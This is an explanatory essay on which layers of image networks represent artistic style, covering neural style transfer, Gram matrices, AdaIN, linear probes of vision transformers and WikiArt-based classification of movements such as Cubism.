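# Where artistic style is represented across the layers of image networks

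## What does it mean to say that a layer represents an artistic style?

An artistic style is a set of features by which people group works of art under an artist, a school or a period. Some neural networks identify the movement a painting belongs to, and others generate pictures in the style of a movement or an artist named in a prompt. These networks compute in stages called layers. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives and passes the result on, and the numbers it produces for a given input are its activations. Early layers are near the input and late layers are near the output. Researchers have asked which layers enable a network to recognise or imitate a style, and whether those layers represent the look of the paint, a general notion such as Cubism, or only the word "Cubism".

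### Content, form, style and movement

A painting's content is what it depicts, and its form is how it depicts that subject, through contour, colour, texture and composition. In Pablo Picasso's *Female Nude* (1910), at the Philadelphia Museum of Art, the content is a woman sitting at a table and holding a glass. The form consists of geometric lines and planes that give the woman, table and glass the same shimmering substance.

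Goodman (1975) argued in *The Status of Style* that style includes some features of a work's content and some of its form. A historian who always writes about battles differs in style from one who always writes about social change, even if their sentences are built the same way. Likewise, Vermeer and de Heem chose different subjects from Dutch life, and that choice is part of how each painter depicted it. A feature counts as stylistic only if it belongs to what the work says, shows or expresses and ties the work to one artist, period, place or school rather than another. In *Female Nude*, the breaking up of a body into planes clearly qualifies. The glass is less certain, but Cubists painted glasses, bottles and guitars so often that these objects at least hint at Cubism.

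Goodman also excluded from style some things that help identify a painter, such as the chemistry of the pigments, a label on the frame and the signature in the corner. Training a network does not impose this exclusion. If a signature is legible in the training images, a classifier can lower its error by using it, and we cannot tell from its accuracy alone whether it did.

An art movement is a historical category as well as a look. Rewald's essay *Cubism* (2004), written for the Metropolitan Museum of Art, attributes the movement to Picasso and Georges Braque, working in Paris between 1907 and 1914. The name came from the critic Louis Vauxcelles, who had seen Braque's landscapes of 1908. Art UK divides mature Cubism into an Analytical phase (1909–11) and a Synthetic phase (1912–14), and *Female Nude* falls in the Analytical phase.

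Movements are harder to define than object classes. The boundaries of "glass" are also unclear, but someone labelling *Female Nude* can at least point to the glass, which they can't do with Cubism. In his 1953 essay "Style", still a standard starting point, the art historian Meyer Schapiro defined style mainly as constant form in the art of a person or group. He conceded that styles "resist systematic classification into perfectly distinct groups" (quoted in Elsner 2003, *Style*).

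One difficulty is that works in the same style may share no single feature. Dobrez and Dobrez (2019), in *Vasari, Schapiro, Schaafsma*, describe a "family resemblance" model that the art historian Whitney Davis borrowed from Wittgenstein. In a series of four works, the first might have feature A, the second A and B, the third B and C, and the fourth C and D. Each work shares a feature with the next, but the first and last have none in common. Dobrez and Dobrez have reservations about this model, but it fits Goodman's view that no one can draw up a fixed list of the elementary properties of style.

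Style terms also depend on one another. According to a handout for Kansas State University's *English 233*, a humanities course, "baroque" makes sense only in contrast to other period styles, so a new period label changes the meaning of the old ones. Membership in a style also depends partly on facts outside the picture. In one of Davis's examples, a Raphael from 1500 and a 1989 copy of it look the same but belong to different periods. A network that receives only the pixels cannot tell them apart.

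Experiments still need style labels, and many take them from WikiArt or ArtBench. WikiArt is an online encyclopedia of art, and the version researchers commonly use has roughly 80,000 pictures in 27 styles. Cubism, Analytical Cubism and Synthetic Cubism are separate classes, so a network can be marked wrong for labeling a Cubist painting "Cubism". ArtBench-10, which Peiyuan Liao and colleagues released in 2022, is tidier, with 60,000 pictures divided equally among ten styles. These include Baroque, Impressionism and the Japanese prints known as ukiyo-e, but not Cubism.

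The difficulty of classifying pictures by style depends a good deal on which styles are chosen. For *Does AI See like Art Historians?*, Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues (2026) drew two sets of 2,500 pictures from WikiArt and deliberately filled each with related styles, such as Baroque and Rococo. The models they tested did well on a control set of five very distinct styles, which suggests that the similarity between styles caused much of the difficulty in the main sets. Art historians do not always accept WikiArt's labels, so a score based on those labels measures agreement with WikiArt's catalogue.

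### What counts as a layer

The convolutional network is the oldest type of network discussed here. Each of its layers is a set of small filters. The first layer slides its filters across the picture, and each filter produces a map of where, and how strongly, a local pattern occurs. These maps are the layer's activations, and the next layer runs its own filters over them. The network shrinks the maps as it goes, so a unit in a late layer depends on a much larger region of the picture than a unit in an early one. VGG-19, a network from 2014 that became widely used in research on style, has sixteen convolutional layers, followed by three layers that combine the resulting maps into scores for object classes.

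A vision transformer starts by cutting the picture into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turning each into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of blocks. In each block an operation called attention moves information between positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. The block adds its result to the vectors that came in instead of replacing them:

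h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

Here h(l) is the set of vectors that enters block l, and f is everything the block computes. This running sum is the residual stream. A layer is a block, and reading "layer 8" usually means reading the residual stream just after the eighth block. Many vision transformers also have one position that corresponds to no patch, the CLS token (short for "classification"), which collects information about the whole image. Evidence of a style could appear in the patch vectors some blocks before it reaches the CLS token, so a claim about depth has to specify the position too.

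CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, combines an image encoder network that turns a picture into a vector with a text encoder network that does the same for a caption. Training moves the vectors of matching pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) lists image search and classification without task-specific training among the uses of such models. To classify *Female Nude* by style, one encodes phrases such as "a Cubist painting" and "a Baroque painting" and checks which vector is closest to the picture's. Each encoder has its own layers. The image encoder may be a convolutional network or a vision transformer, which works on image patches. The text encoder is a transformer that works on pieces of words (tokens).

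Vision-language models answer in text. In the common design that Lin and colleagues describe, an image encoder, often CLIP's, feeds a bridge module, which converts the image's vectors into a form that a large language model can process alongside the vectors for words. "Layer 20" is therefore ambiguous unless the component is named. The language model has its own residual stream, and Limpijankit and colleagues took their readings there as the model produced the first token of a style's name.

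Text-to-image generators mostly work by diffusion. During training, the developers add noise to pictures and the network learns to predict what they added. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, while a text encoder supplies vectors for the prompt. In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely studied generator, the part that removes the noise is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the picture to a coarse version and then enlarges it again. The prompt enters through cross-attention layers. At each location in the picture, such a layer computes a weight for every token of the prompt and adds in the correspondingly weighted mix:

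softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q comes from the picture, K and V come from the prompt, and d is the dimension of the vectors in Q and K. The softmax turns the match between a location and each token into weights that sum to one. If "Cubist" receives a large weight at some location, the layer's output there draws heavily on the information that the text encoder attached to that token.

Stable Diffusion 3 and similar systems replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, a stack of blocks like those of a vision transformer. Stable Diffusion 3 processes the image and the prompt together through joint attention, so it has no separate cross-attention layers to examine. Depth also means something different in a diffusion transformer, because the resolution stays the same throughout, while a U-Net is coarsest in the middle. Both kinds of network run at every denoising step, so a style may depend on a particular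 layer during only some of the steps.

### Decodable and used

The usual way to find out what a layer represents is to train a linear probe. A researcher runs pictures labelled by style through the network, leaving the network unchanged, and records the activations at one layer. The probe is a simple classifier that takes those activations as input. For each style, it multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results, then picks the style with the highest total. If it does well on pictures not used to fit the weights, style is decodable from that layer. On ArtBench, which has ten styles with equal numbers of pictures, the probe's accuracy should be compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

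A good probe score is limited evidence that a layer represents a style, because the probe may have learned from its labels how to group simpler features. Consider again the four works with features A to D, and suppose that a layer records each feature as a separate number, one if present and zero if not. A probe that adds the four numbers and accepts any total of at least one will accept all four works and reject everything that has none of the features. It classifies the movement perfectly, even though nothing in the layer represents the movement itself.

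A high probe score also does not establish that the rest of the network uses the information. In a network with a residual stream, each block adds to what is already there, so a probe could find a trace of colour or brushwork from the first block at every depth, even if that trace never affects the output.

Testing whether a network uses information about style requires a causal intervention, which means changing the activations, inputs or weights at a chosen place and measuring how the output changes. Lin and colleagues draw the same contrast, between passive diagnosis and active perturbation. Suppose a researcher feeds *Female Nude* to a vision-language model and overwrites the activations at layer 8 with those from a Baroque portrait. If the answer changes from "Cubism" to "Baroque", something in those activations affects the answer. But the swap also replaced information about the woman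 and the glass with information about another sitter, so a more precise test would change only the component that seems to carry the style.

Interventions need a comparison, because almost any damage can make a network perform worse. When Limpijankit and colleagues blurred the parts of a painting most associated with its style, they also blurred randomly chosen parts of the same number and size. Blurring the input can show which regions of a painting matter, but it cannot by itself show which layer represents the style. A null result is also ambiguous, because removing information from one place may change nothing if the same information is available elsewhere.

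"This layer represents Cubism" can mean that Cubism is decodable from the layer, which probes can test. It can also mean that the network uses the information about Cubism in that layer to produce its answer or image, which only interventions can establish.

### Three explanations

A layer that passes both tests could still represent style in different ways. On the texture explanation, the network represents a style as visual surface statistics, such as colour and brushwork. It would represent *Female Nude* as Cubist because of its small planes and how light falls on them, regardless of what they depict.

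The category explanation attributes more to the network, namely a general concept of a style that is independent of subject matter and of the style's name. The activations for *Female Nude*, a Cubist landscape and a Cubist guitar would then share something that matching colours and brushwork could not explain.

The lexical explanation is that a layer responds to the name of a style or to surface features of the training text, such as spelling and word frequency. The activations for "Cubism" might then resemble those for "cubicle", or for similarly rare art terms, and contain no information about the planes or guitars in Cubist paintings.

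More than one of these explanations may be true of the same network at different depths. A vision-language model could represent texture in the first blocks of its image encoder and a category in later ones, while the last blocks of its language model have to represent words because the model outputs words. Evidence for the lexical explanation in those last blocks would be only weak evidence for it in the image encoder. The explanations predict different results when an experiment separately varies a picture's look, its subject and the name of its style.

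## Why was style first located in the texture statistics of early and middle layers?

Most of the early support for the texture explanation came from neural style transfer, a technique for giving a photograph the look of a painting. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) introduced it in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*. They rendered a photograph of the Neckarfront, the riverside in Tübingen, in the style of five paintings, including Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* and Picasso's *Femme nue assise*. The buildings stayed where they were, while the colours and small-scale structure came from the painting. They used VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects, without any style labels.

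### Content as activations, style as correlations

The sixteen convolutional layers of VGG-19 fall into five groups, and the feature maps shrink after each group. The name conv4_2 means the second layer of the fourth group, the tenth overall.

To see what a layer retains, Gatys and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted its pixels step by step until its activations at that layer matched those of the original picture. The quantity they minimised was the squared difference between the two sets of activations, F for the new picture and P for the original:

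L_content = ½ Σ (F − P)²

In "A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style", matching conv1_1, conv2_1 or conv3_1 reproduced the original image almost perfectly. Matching conv4_1 or conv5_1 preserved the objects and their arrangement but lost the exact pixels. The paper therefore used a fairly late layer, conv4_2, to match content, because it keeps the objects in place while allowing their surface appearance to change.

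For style they needed a description that ignores where things are. They had one from their earlier work on textures, *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015). Gravel looks much the same in every part of a photograph of gravel, so a description of its texture can leave out position. Their texture model records only how strongly each pair of channels responds together, a channel being the map that one filter produces. If F is a matrix with one row per channel and one column per position, these correlations form the Gram matrix:

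G = FFᵀ

Take a layer with two channels and four positions. Suppose the first channel detects diagonal edges and has the activations F1 = (1, 0, 0, 1), while the second detects brown paint and has F2 = (0, 2, 2, 0). Each entry of G multiplies two channels position by position and adds up the results. F1 with itself gives 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 2, F2 with itself gives 8, and F1 with F2 gives 0, because the edges and the brown never coincide:

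G = [[2, 0], [0, 8]]

Now move the brown paint onto the edges, so that F2 = (2, 0, 0, 2). There is as much of each feature as before, but they now occur together:

G = [[2, 4], [4, 8]]

Shuffling the positions in both channels together does not change the Gram matrix G, because each entry is a sum over positions and the order of the terms does not matter. With F1 = (1, 1, 0, 0) and F2 = (2, 2, 0, 0), G is still [[2, 4], [4, 8]], so it records that brown edges occur but not where they are.

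A Gram matrix keeps some small-scale layout, because each activation summarises a patch of the picture. In VGG-19 the patch is 3 pixels wide at conv1_1, 24 at conv3_1 and 156 at conv5_1. A Gram matrix from conv1_1 therefore holds little more than colours and tiny edges. One from conv5_1 could capture a whole facet of a Cubist figure, or the neck of a guitar, but not its position in the painting.

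The style loss compares the new picture's Gram matrices, G, with the painting's, A. For a layer with N channels and M positions, the contribution is

E = Σ (G − A)² / (4N²M²)

Gatys and colleagues averaged this over conv1_1, conv2_1, conv3_1, conv4_1 and conv5_1, with a weight of 1/5 each. They then started from noise again and minimised both losses at once:

L_total = α L_content + β L_style

The ratio α/β sets the weight on content relative to style. It was 1/1,000 for the Turner, Van Gogh and Munch, and 1/10,000 for the Picasso and a Kandinsky, which puts relatively more weight on style. Too much weight on style produces a textured version of the painting in which the photograph hardly shows, while too much on content leaves the buildings clear but the painting's look weak. Usually no picture satisfies both demands perfectly, and according to the paper, content and style do not separate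 completely.

### How deep the style layers go

Gatys and colleagues also varied how many layers the style loss included. Matching only conv1_1 transferred the smallest structures. Adding deeper layers transferred larger and more complex structures and made the picture look smoother and more continuous. The most attractive results usually came from including layers up to conv5_1.

The deepest style layer, conv5_1, lies three layers beyond the content layer, which fits poorly with the common summary that style is early and content is late. The method separates style from content mainly by summing activations over positions for style and keeping their positions for content. The choice of layers is also fairly flexible. *Exploring the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2016) repainted a photograph of a cat using conv3_1 and conv5_1 for style, and the earlier layers conv1_1 and conv2_1, along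 with conv4_1 and conv4_2, for content.

Better support for the early and middle layers came from a faster method. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, dropped the correlations between channels and matched only each channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ. Their operation, AdaIN, takes the activations x of the photograph and y of the painting and computes, for each channel,

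AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

Suppose a channel has the activations (1, 0, 0, 1) for the photograph, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and that its mean and standard deviation for the painting are both 1. AdaIN changes the photograph's activations to (2, 0, 0, 2), which keeps their spatial pattern but matches the painting's mean and standard deviation. Huang and Belongie give the example of a channel that detects a certain kind of brushstroke. A painting full of such strokes has a high average activation in that channel, and AdaIN gives the photograph the same average.

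These statistics are much cruder than a Gram matrix. In the earlier example, the brown channel has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 whether the brown falls on the edges or between them, so AdaIN cannot distinguish the two cases. For a layer with 512 channels, AdaIN uses 1,024 numbers, while the Gram matrix has more than 130,000 distinct entries.

Even so, the results were competitive with those of the original method, though slightly worse on some pictures, and the system produced them nearly a thousand times faster. It runs both pictures through VGG-19 only as far as the start of the fourth group, the ninth of the sixteen convolutional layers, and applies AdaIN there. A second network, trained on about 80,000 photographs and a similar number of paintings, turns the adjusted activations back into a picture. The style loss used to train it compares means and standard deviations from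 only the first four groups. Huang and Belongie report that a Gram loss gives similar results. A convincing imitation therefore required no layers beyond the middle of VGG-19.

Huang and Belongie also tested whether channel statistics carry style. Earlier style-transfer networks had improved when their designers added instance normalisation, which sets the mean and standard deviation of every channel to fixed values for each picture separately. One proposed reason was that this removes differences in contrast. But when Huang and Belongie gave all the training pictures the same contrast, instance normalisation still worked better than normalising a whole batch of pictures together. Most of this advantage disappeared when they first rendered all the pictures in one style. This suggests that instance normalisation largely removes style, although "style" here means whatever another style-transfer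 network had imposed.

### Imitating a look and representing a movement

Both methods show that these statistics are enough to imitate the look of a particular painting. For example, anyone who knows *The Starry Night* can recognize its swirls in the sky over Tübingen.

Style transfer is much weaker evidence about what VGG-19 itself represents. No layer of the network computes a Gram matrix; the researchers compute it from the activations, leaving out the final layers. They showed that a painting's surface statistics can be decoded from VGG-19, but not whether the network uses them for anything. Gatys and colleagues conjectured that it might, because a network trained to recognise a house in any light or material has to learn to separate what the thing is from how it looks, but style transfer doesn't test this.

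Style transfer also matches the statistics of one painting at a time. A Cubist nude in browns and a Cubist landscape in greens have different Gram matrices, and nothing in the procedure groups them as Cubist. For evidence that these statistics capture a general category such as Cubism, we have to check whether they sort many paintings by movement.

### Classifying paintings by their Gram matrices

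Gatys and colleagues guessed that their style representation might classify art better than raw activations do. *Neural Style Representations and the Large-Scale Classification of Artistic Style* (Johnson, 2016) tested that representation on 76,449 paintings, mostly from WikiArt, in 70 styles. Johnson ran the paintings through VGG-19, computed the Gram matrix at the first layer of each group, and trained a separate classifier for each of those layers. The classifiers were random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees. Johnson kept a tenth of the paintings for testing.

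| Input to the classifier | Number of features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gram matrix, group 1 | 2,016 | 27.84% |
| Gram matrix, group 2 | 8,128 | 28.97% |
| Gram matrix, group 3 | 32,640 | 33.46% |
| Gram matrix, group 4 | 130,816 | 9.79% |
| Gram matrix, group 5 | 130,816 | 10.18% |

Random guessing among 70 styles would be 1.4% accurate, so each of these matrices contains some information about style. Accuracy peaks at the third group and then drops sharply, which looks like direct evidence that style is represented in the early and middle layers.

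I would not put much weight on the collapse in accuracy. The deeper matrices have four times as many features as the third, and nearly twice as many as there were training paintings, so the classifier's task became harder at the same point where accuracy fell. By contrast, Wei-Ta Chu and Yi-Ling Wu found in work from 2016 and 2018 that the Gram matrix of conv5_1 was among the best features for classifying style, according to *Style-based Clustering of Visual Artworks and the Play of Neural Style-Representations* (Dangeti, Gajula and colleagues, 2024). The datasets and classifiers differed, so this doesn't show that the deep layers are better either.

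Johnson's feature counts match the number of pairs of different channels, so the classifiers' inputs apparently left out the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which records how strongly each channel responds on its own. AdaIN relies on closely related information, so the table may understate what surface statistics can do.

In *Towards the Algorithmic Detection of Artistic Style*, Johnson (2019) also trained a single linear classifier on all five matrices, which scored only 13%. That score is a poor measure of the combined representation because, as Johnson explains, hardware limits constrained the training, which was probably not optimal.

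A convolutional network that Johnson trained from scratch on the same paintings reached 27.47% accuracy, below the result for the Gram matrix from the third group. A 50-layer network already trained to recognise objects reached 36.99% after Johnson trained it further on the style labels. Johnson concluded that Gram representations are relevant to style but do not fully capture the art historian's notion of it. Part of the shortfall must come from the overlap between the 70 styles.

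Outputs from convolutional layers seem to add useful information to a network's final summary of a picture. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2021) cites several studies that classified styles and artists better by combining the two than by using the final summary alone. The paper uses the same combination for its own measure of style.

### Clustering without labels

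Clustering is a stricter test than classification because the algorithm groups pictures only by the similarity of their features, without using labels. The researcher then compares the groups with art movements.

Dangeti and colleagues grouped the paintings in the full WikiArt dataset by their image features and compared the groups with the dataset's 27 movements. They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. Gram features from conv5_1 scored 0.042. The best features they tried, from a vision transformer trained on pictures tagged with artists, media and movements, scored 0.12. On a smaller set with 150 pictures per movement, the scores were 0.051 and 0.25.

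The Gram figure is limited because Dangeti and colleagues averaged each 512-by-512 matrix down to 512 numbers to make the computation manageable, which discards information about which channels occur together. But features from newer style-transfer systems, which were not averaged this way, also matched the movements poorly. Those from Mamba-ST, a 2024 system, scored 0.053 on the smaller set.

The same Mamba-ST features did well when style meant visual format. DomainNet contains pictures of everyday objects in six formats, such as clip art, infographics and photographs. Grouping 3,000 of these pictures by their Mamba-ST features matched the formats with a score of 0.514 and the objects depicted with a score of 0.012. Six formats are easier to separate than 27 art movements, which accounts for some of the difference from the art-movement results. Still, the features clearly capture a picture's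 look and little of its subject, and that look corresponds only loosely to art movements.

Dangeti and colleagues argue that the labels are part of the problem. WikiArt files Edvard Munch's *The Scream* and *Night* under Expressionism, although their brushstrokes differ markedly, and it has pictures titled *Separation* under both Expressionism and Symbolism. The researchers also asked 25 people with some interest in art to rate five groupings of the same 450 pictures, without telling them that one followed WikiArt's movements. The participants did not consider the WikiArt grouping a good grouping by style. The survey was small and let participants use any definition of style, so it is better evidence about everyday judgments of visual similarity than about art history.

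In a 2026 follow-up, *Artistic Style and the Play of Neural Style Representations*, Dangeti, Gajula and colleagues report that models' groupings often differ profoundly from historical ones, and they credit the models with "perceptual truths". I think that phrase goes too far, because a low score against movement labels could reflect either a coherent alternative grouping or a muddled one. Their intermediate paper, *Enhancing Artwork Style Clustering via Neural Representation Re-Alignment* (2025), better supports the idea that people can recognise a better grouping. Adjusting the features with human preferences substantially improved the clusters, though how much depended on the features and on the definition of style.

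Surface statistics are also an imperfect model of human perception. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) examines Gram matrices from several networks and reports a mismatch even for texture, which Gatys and colleagues first used them to model.

An earlier paper, *Exploring the structure of a real-time, arbitrary neural artistic stylization network* (2017), gives more support to the idea that a style-transfer network can learn something beyond texture. Its network compresses the style of any picture into 100 numbers, without using style labels. Waffles, checkerboards and zebra stripes each ended up in their own region of the space these numbers define, but the arrangement also reflected similarity of meaning. The researchers judged this by inspecting the arrangement, and pictures with related meanings often look alike, so it is hard to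 say how much of the grouping goes beyond appearance. Separating meaning from appearance requires pictures whose content and style vary independently. Style transfer can produce such pictures, as in the University of Toronto's *Zero-shot style transfer and content/style probing*.

How far a shared look can define a movement probably depends on the movement. In *Style or Signature?*, Ashton (2026) classified 320 paintings by comparing the final outputs of current image encoders, first allowing comparisons with other works by the same painter and then excluding them. With CLIP, excluding them lowered accuracy only from 85% to 80% on Cubism and from 94% to 90% on Impressionism, but from 71% to 51% on Surrealism. Ashton's explanation is that Cubists and Impressionists share a way of handling form and surface, whereas Surrealists share an interest in dreams and incongruous combinations. Ashton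 did not match the paintings for subject, so Cubism's many still lifes may also have kept its accuracy high. If the explanation is right, texture statistics could help identify a Cubist painting by an unfamiliar artist, but would be much less help in grouping Dalí with Miró as Surrealists.

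## At what depth can style and art movement be read from an image encoder?

VGG-19 was trained to recognise objects, and Gram matrices computed from it separated paintings by movement only loosely. A network trained on movement labels might develop a better representation. In *The Shape of Art History in the Eyes of the Machine*, Elgammal, Mazzone and colleagues (2018) trained several convolutional networks to classify paintings by style and then examined their activations. They used 76,921 WikiArt paintings in 20 styles. They merged the three Cubist classes into one and left out Symbolism, because WikiArt had filed paintings from various other styles under it.

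### Networks trained to name movements

Extra depth improved style classification only modestly. AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, classified 58.2% of the test paintings correctly, and a 152-layer ResNet reached 63.7%. Both had already learned to recognise objects in photographs. Elgammal and colleagues suggest that a shallow network may be enough for classifying style. Their suggestion concerns how many layers a network needs, so a deep network could still form its representation of style in its later layers.

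To make the activations easier to interpret, the researchers added two narrower layers, of 1,024 and 512 units, just before the output and trained the networks further. The reported results come from the 512-unit layer, the last one before the style scores, so they don't show where in the network style first becomes readable.

Elgammal and colleagues analysed this layer with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of activations varies most. For 1,485 paintings, mostly important Western works, six to ten directions accounted for 95% of the variation, depending on the network, and the first two alone accounted for 60% to 74%. The researchers consider this small number of factors an intrinsic property of art history, but the design of the networks explains it at least as well. Before they added the narrow layers, it took 201 directions to account for 95% of the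 variation in the pretrained AlexNet and 491 in the ResNet. A layer that only has to separate 20 classes can discard most other differences between paintings, and the averages of 20 classes span at most 19 dimensions.

The art historian Heinrich Wölfflin (1864–1945) described the change from Renaissance to Baroque through five contrasts, including planar versus recessional space and linear versus painterly form. Elgammal and colleagues collected art historians' ratings of 1,000 paintings on each contrast. In every network, the first direction correlated most with planar versus recessional (0.37 to 0.53, ignoring the sign) and the second with linear versus painterly (0.26 to 0.48). These correlations are moderate, and the strongest accounts for about 28% of the variation in the ratings. The networks also learned some distinctions outside Wölfflin's scheme, since the dimension that best separated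 Impressionism from Post-Impressionism had almost no correlation with any of the five contrasts.

The paintings also fell roughly into chronological order, although the training included no dates. In a plot of the first two directions, they formed a circle from the Renaissance through Baroque and Impressionism to Cubism and abstract art, which lay close to the Renaissance. The correlation between position in this plot and year of creation was 0.57 to 0.77. Cézanne's paintings lay between Impressionism and Cubism, where art historians would put them.

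A network can roughly reproduce this chronological order just by placing similar-looking styles side by side, because each movement belongs to a limited period and movements close in time often look alike. Elgammal and colleagues themselves give visual similarity as the main explanation. They also argue that the networks cannot be relying on subject matter, because Renaissance and abstract paintings lie close together but depict very different things. This conclusion is too strong, because the evidence shows only that subject matter does not determine those two directions on its own. A network could still use subjects such as saints or haystacks to separate other styles.

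### One painting's style in a frozen encoder

A network trained on movement labels should represent movements near its output, whatever its earlier layers do. Style is less certain to survive in an encoder that wasn't trained to recognise it. *Probing vision transformers across abstraction and style*, an unsigned and undated web report from the University of Toronto, describes a test with pictures whose content and style vary independently.

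The researchers took 1,000 photographs, ten of each of 100 kinds of object, and 1,000 paintings from ArtBench. They used AdaIN to render every photograph in the style of every painting, producing a million pictures.

They tested five encoders with the same architecture, a vision transformer with 12 blocks and 16-pixel patches. The encoders differ in what they learned to do:

- The supervised encoder learned to name objects.
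- CLIP learned to match pictures with captions.
- BEiT3 learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures and texts.
- DINOv3 learned to produce similar outputs for different views of the same picture.
- MAE learned to reconstruct hidden patches of a picture.

DINOv3 and MAE learned from pictures alone, without captions or object labels.

The researchers froze each encoder and took the CLS token, a vector of 768 numbers, after each of the 12 blocks. At every depth they fitted two separate linear maps, one for the object and one for the style, each turning the 768 numbers into as many as 256. Training works on pairs of pictures. If s is the cosine similarity between the two mapped vectors, the estimated probability that the pictures share a label is

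p = σ(a·s + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a and b are constants that training adjusts. The training raises p for pairs with the same label and lowers it for all others, with more weight on the pairs that the map still gets wrong.

The researchers tested each map by finding every picture's nearest neighbour by cosine similarity and calculating Recall@1, the share of pictures whose nearest neighbour has the right label. According to the University of Toronto's account of the data, they held back a fifth of the paintings to test on unfamiliar styles, and two of the ten photographs of each object to test on unfamiliar content, so a map could not succeed merely by memorising its training pictures.

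In the late layers of all five encoders, the raw CLS token gave a style Recall@1 of less than 1%. With the 256-number style map, the figure rose to about 88%.

A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a CLS token had only four numbers, standing for cat, dog, *The Starry Night* and *The Scream*, and that content had three times the weight of style:

- cat in the style of *The Starry Night*: (3, 0, 1, 0)
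- cat in the style of *The Scream*: (3, 0, 0, 1)
- dog in the style of *The Starry Night*: (0, 3, 1, 0)

The cosine similarity between the two cats is 0.9. Between the cat and the dog in the style of *The Starry Night* it is 0.1, so plain similarity matches the cats. A linear map that keeps only the last two numbers turns the three vectors into (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The cat and dog in the same style now have a similarity of 1, and the two cats have a similarity of 0. The original vectors therefore contained the style, but in directions that contribute little to their overall similarity.

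The raw score of under 1% is a poor measure of how weakly the encoder represents style, because the picture set makes the score especially low. Each photograph appears only once in each style, so a neighbour in the right style always comes from a different photograph, while the same photograph appears in many wrong styles. An encoder that weighted content only slightly more than style could therefore fail on nearly every picture.

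Style also seems to require few dimensions. The map performed nearly as well when the researchers kept only a small first part of the 256 numbers and rescaled it to unit length.

The maps do not fully separate style from content. When the style map returned a picture in the wrong style, that picture was more likely to show the same kind of object as the original if the map had more output numbers or came from a deeper layer. The University of Toronto researchers call this content leaking into the style map. They measured the share of errors that showed the same kind of object, so a better map could make fewer such errors in total even as their share rises. Style leaks into the content map too. The report shows 30 wrong neighbours from DINOv3's content map, including a lobster returned for broccoli, and most of them have the same style as the original. The researchers selected these examples,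 so they do not give an error rate.

The style map recovers something much narrower than what an art historian means by style. Each "style" is a single painting, so two Monets count as two different styles. AdaIN also transfers only the means and standard deviations of channels in VGG-19, so the labels necessarily describe texture. A photograph of a lobster rendered with the statistics of Picasso's *Female Nude* might take on the browns and the small facets, but AdaIN would not rebuild the lobster from planes. The 88% is good evidence that late CLS tokens retain the look AdaIN imposes, but hardly any evidence that they group paintings into movements.

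The result does count against one version of the lexical explanation. The trained maps also raised style retrieval for DINOv3 and MAE, so an encoder can contain readable information about style without having learned from text.

### Middle, late and final layers

Style can survive into the late layers and still be easier to find earlier. *Chameleon* (2026) describes a system for inserting an object into a picture in a different style, such as a photographed car into a sketch. Its developers needed to separate content from style, and they compared layers of a larger DINOv3 with 24 blocks to find out where to read each. They measured the cosine similarity of pictures that share a style but not their content, and of pictures that share their content but not a style:

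| Layers of DINOv3 | Same style, different content | Same content, different style | Style margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–14 | 0.874 | 0.902 | −0.028 |
| 18–20 | 0.655 | 0.911 | −0.257 |

The margin is the first similarity minus the second, so a negative value means that content outweighs style. Content outweighs style slightly in the middle layers and by much more in the later ones. The similarity between pictures with the same content hardly changes with depth, but pictures of different things become less similar, even when they share a style. This need not destroy any information about style, and it would produce the kind of raw scores that the University of Toronto found in late CLS tokens.

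The developers then trained small two-layer networks to extract style and content from these activations. The style margin rose to 0.927 when style was extracted from layers 12–14 and to 0.885 when it was extracted from layers 18–20. It reached only 0.244 when both networks used layer 24, the last. With this method, style is almost as recoverable three quarters of the way through DINOv3 as in the middle, but much less recoverable at the end.

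These figures depend on the method as well as on depth. A two-layer network can extract patterns that a linear map cannot, and the training used Gram matrices from layers 12–14 to measure style similarity, which may have favoured those layers. The content margin also fell at layer 24, from 0.948 to 0.680, so the last layer was a worse source for both style and content. The University of Toronto's 88% came from a smaller encoder and a different measure, so the two results don't contradict each other.

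A Gram matrix of this kind comes from the patch vectors and not from the CLS token. *Gram-MMD* (2026), a paper on measuring how realistic images look, gives the formula for a transformer. If P is a matrix with one column for each of N patches, then

G = PPᵀ / N

A Gram matrix of patch features sums over positions and so discards them, as it does in a convolutional network. The CLS token can collect information about composition as well as texture, though what it contains depends on the encoder's training objective. A University of Toronto paper compares CLS tokens with patch-based and Gram features on stylised photographs, but these images are a poor test of which is better, because AdaIN created their styles from statistics closely related to those in a Gram matrix. In real paintings, composition could help to identify a movement, and a Gram matrix would miss most of it.

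*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) annotated about 6,600 features across all the layers of three vision transformers. Colours and lines were common in the early layers, and objects became more prominent later. This is some evidence that a feature's depth is a clue to what it represents, with texture in the early layers and concepts in the late ones.

*Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) reports a different result for texture. Linear probes for texture categories were tested at an early, a middle and a deep layer of several networks. Accuracy was highest at the last layer in every network except iGPT, where it peaked in the middle. The probes did not transfer from the original texture photographs to the study's other sets of textures, so they may have relied on features specific to those photographs.

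The two findings are compatible, because a probe can recognise a texture by combining many late features, even if none of them responds to texture alone. If texture is most readable in late layers, finding style there does not favour the category explanation over the texture explanation.

### Movements in real paintings, with and without captions

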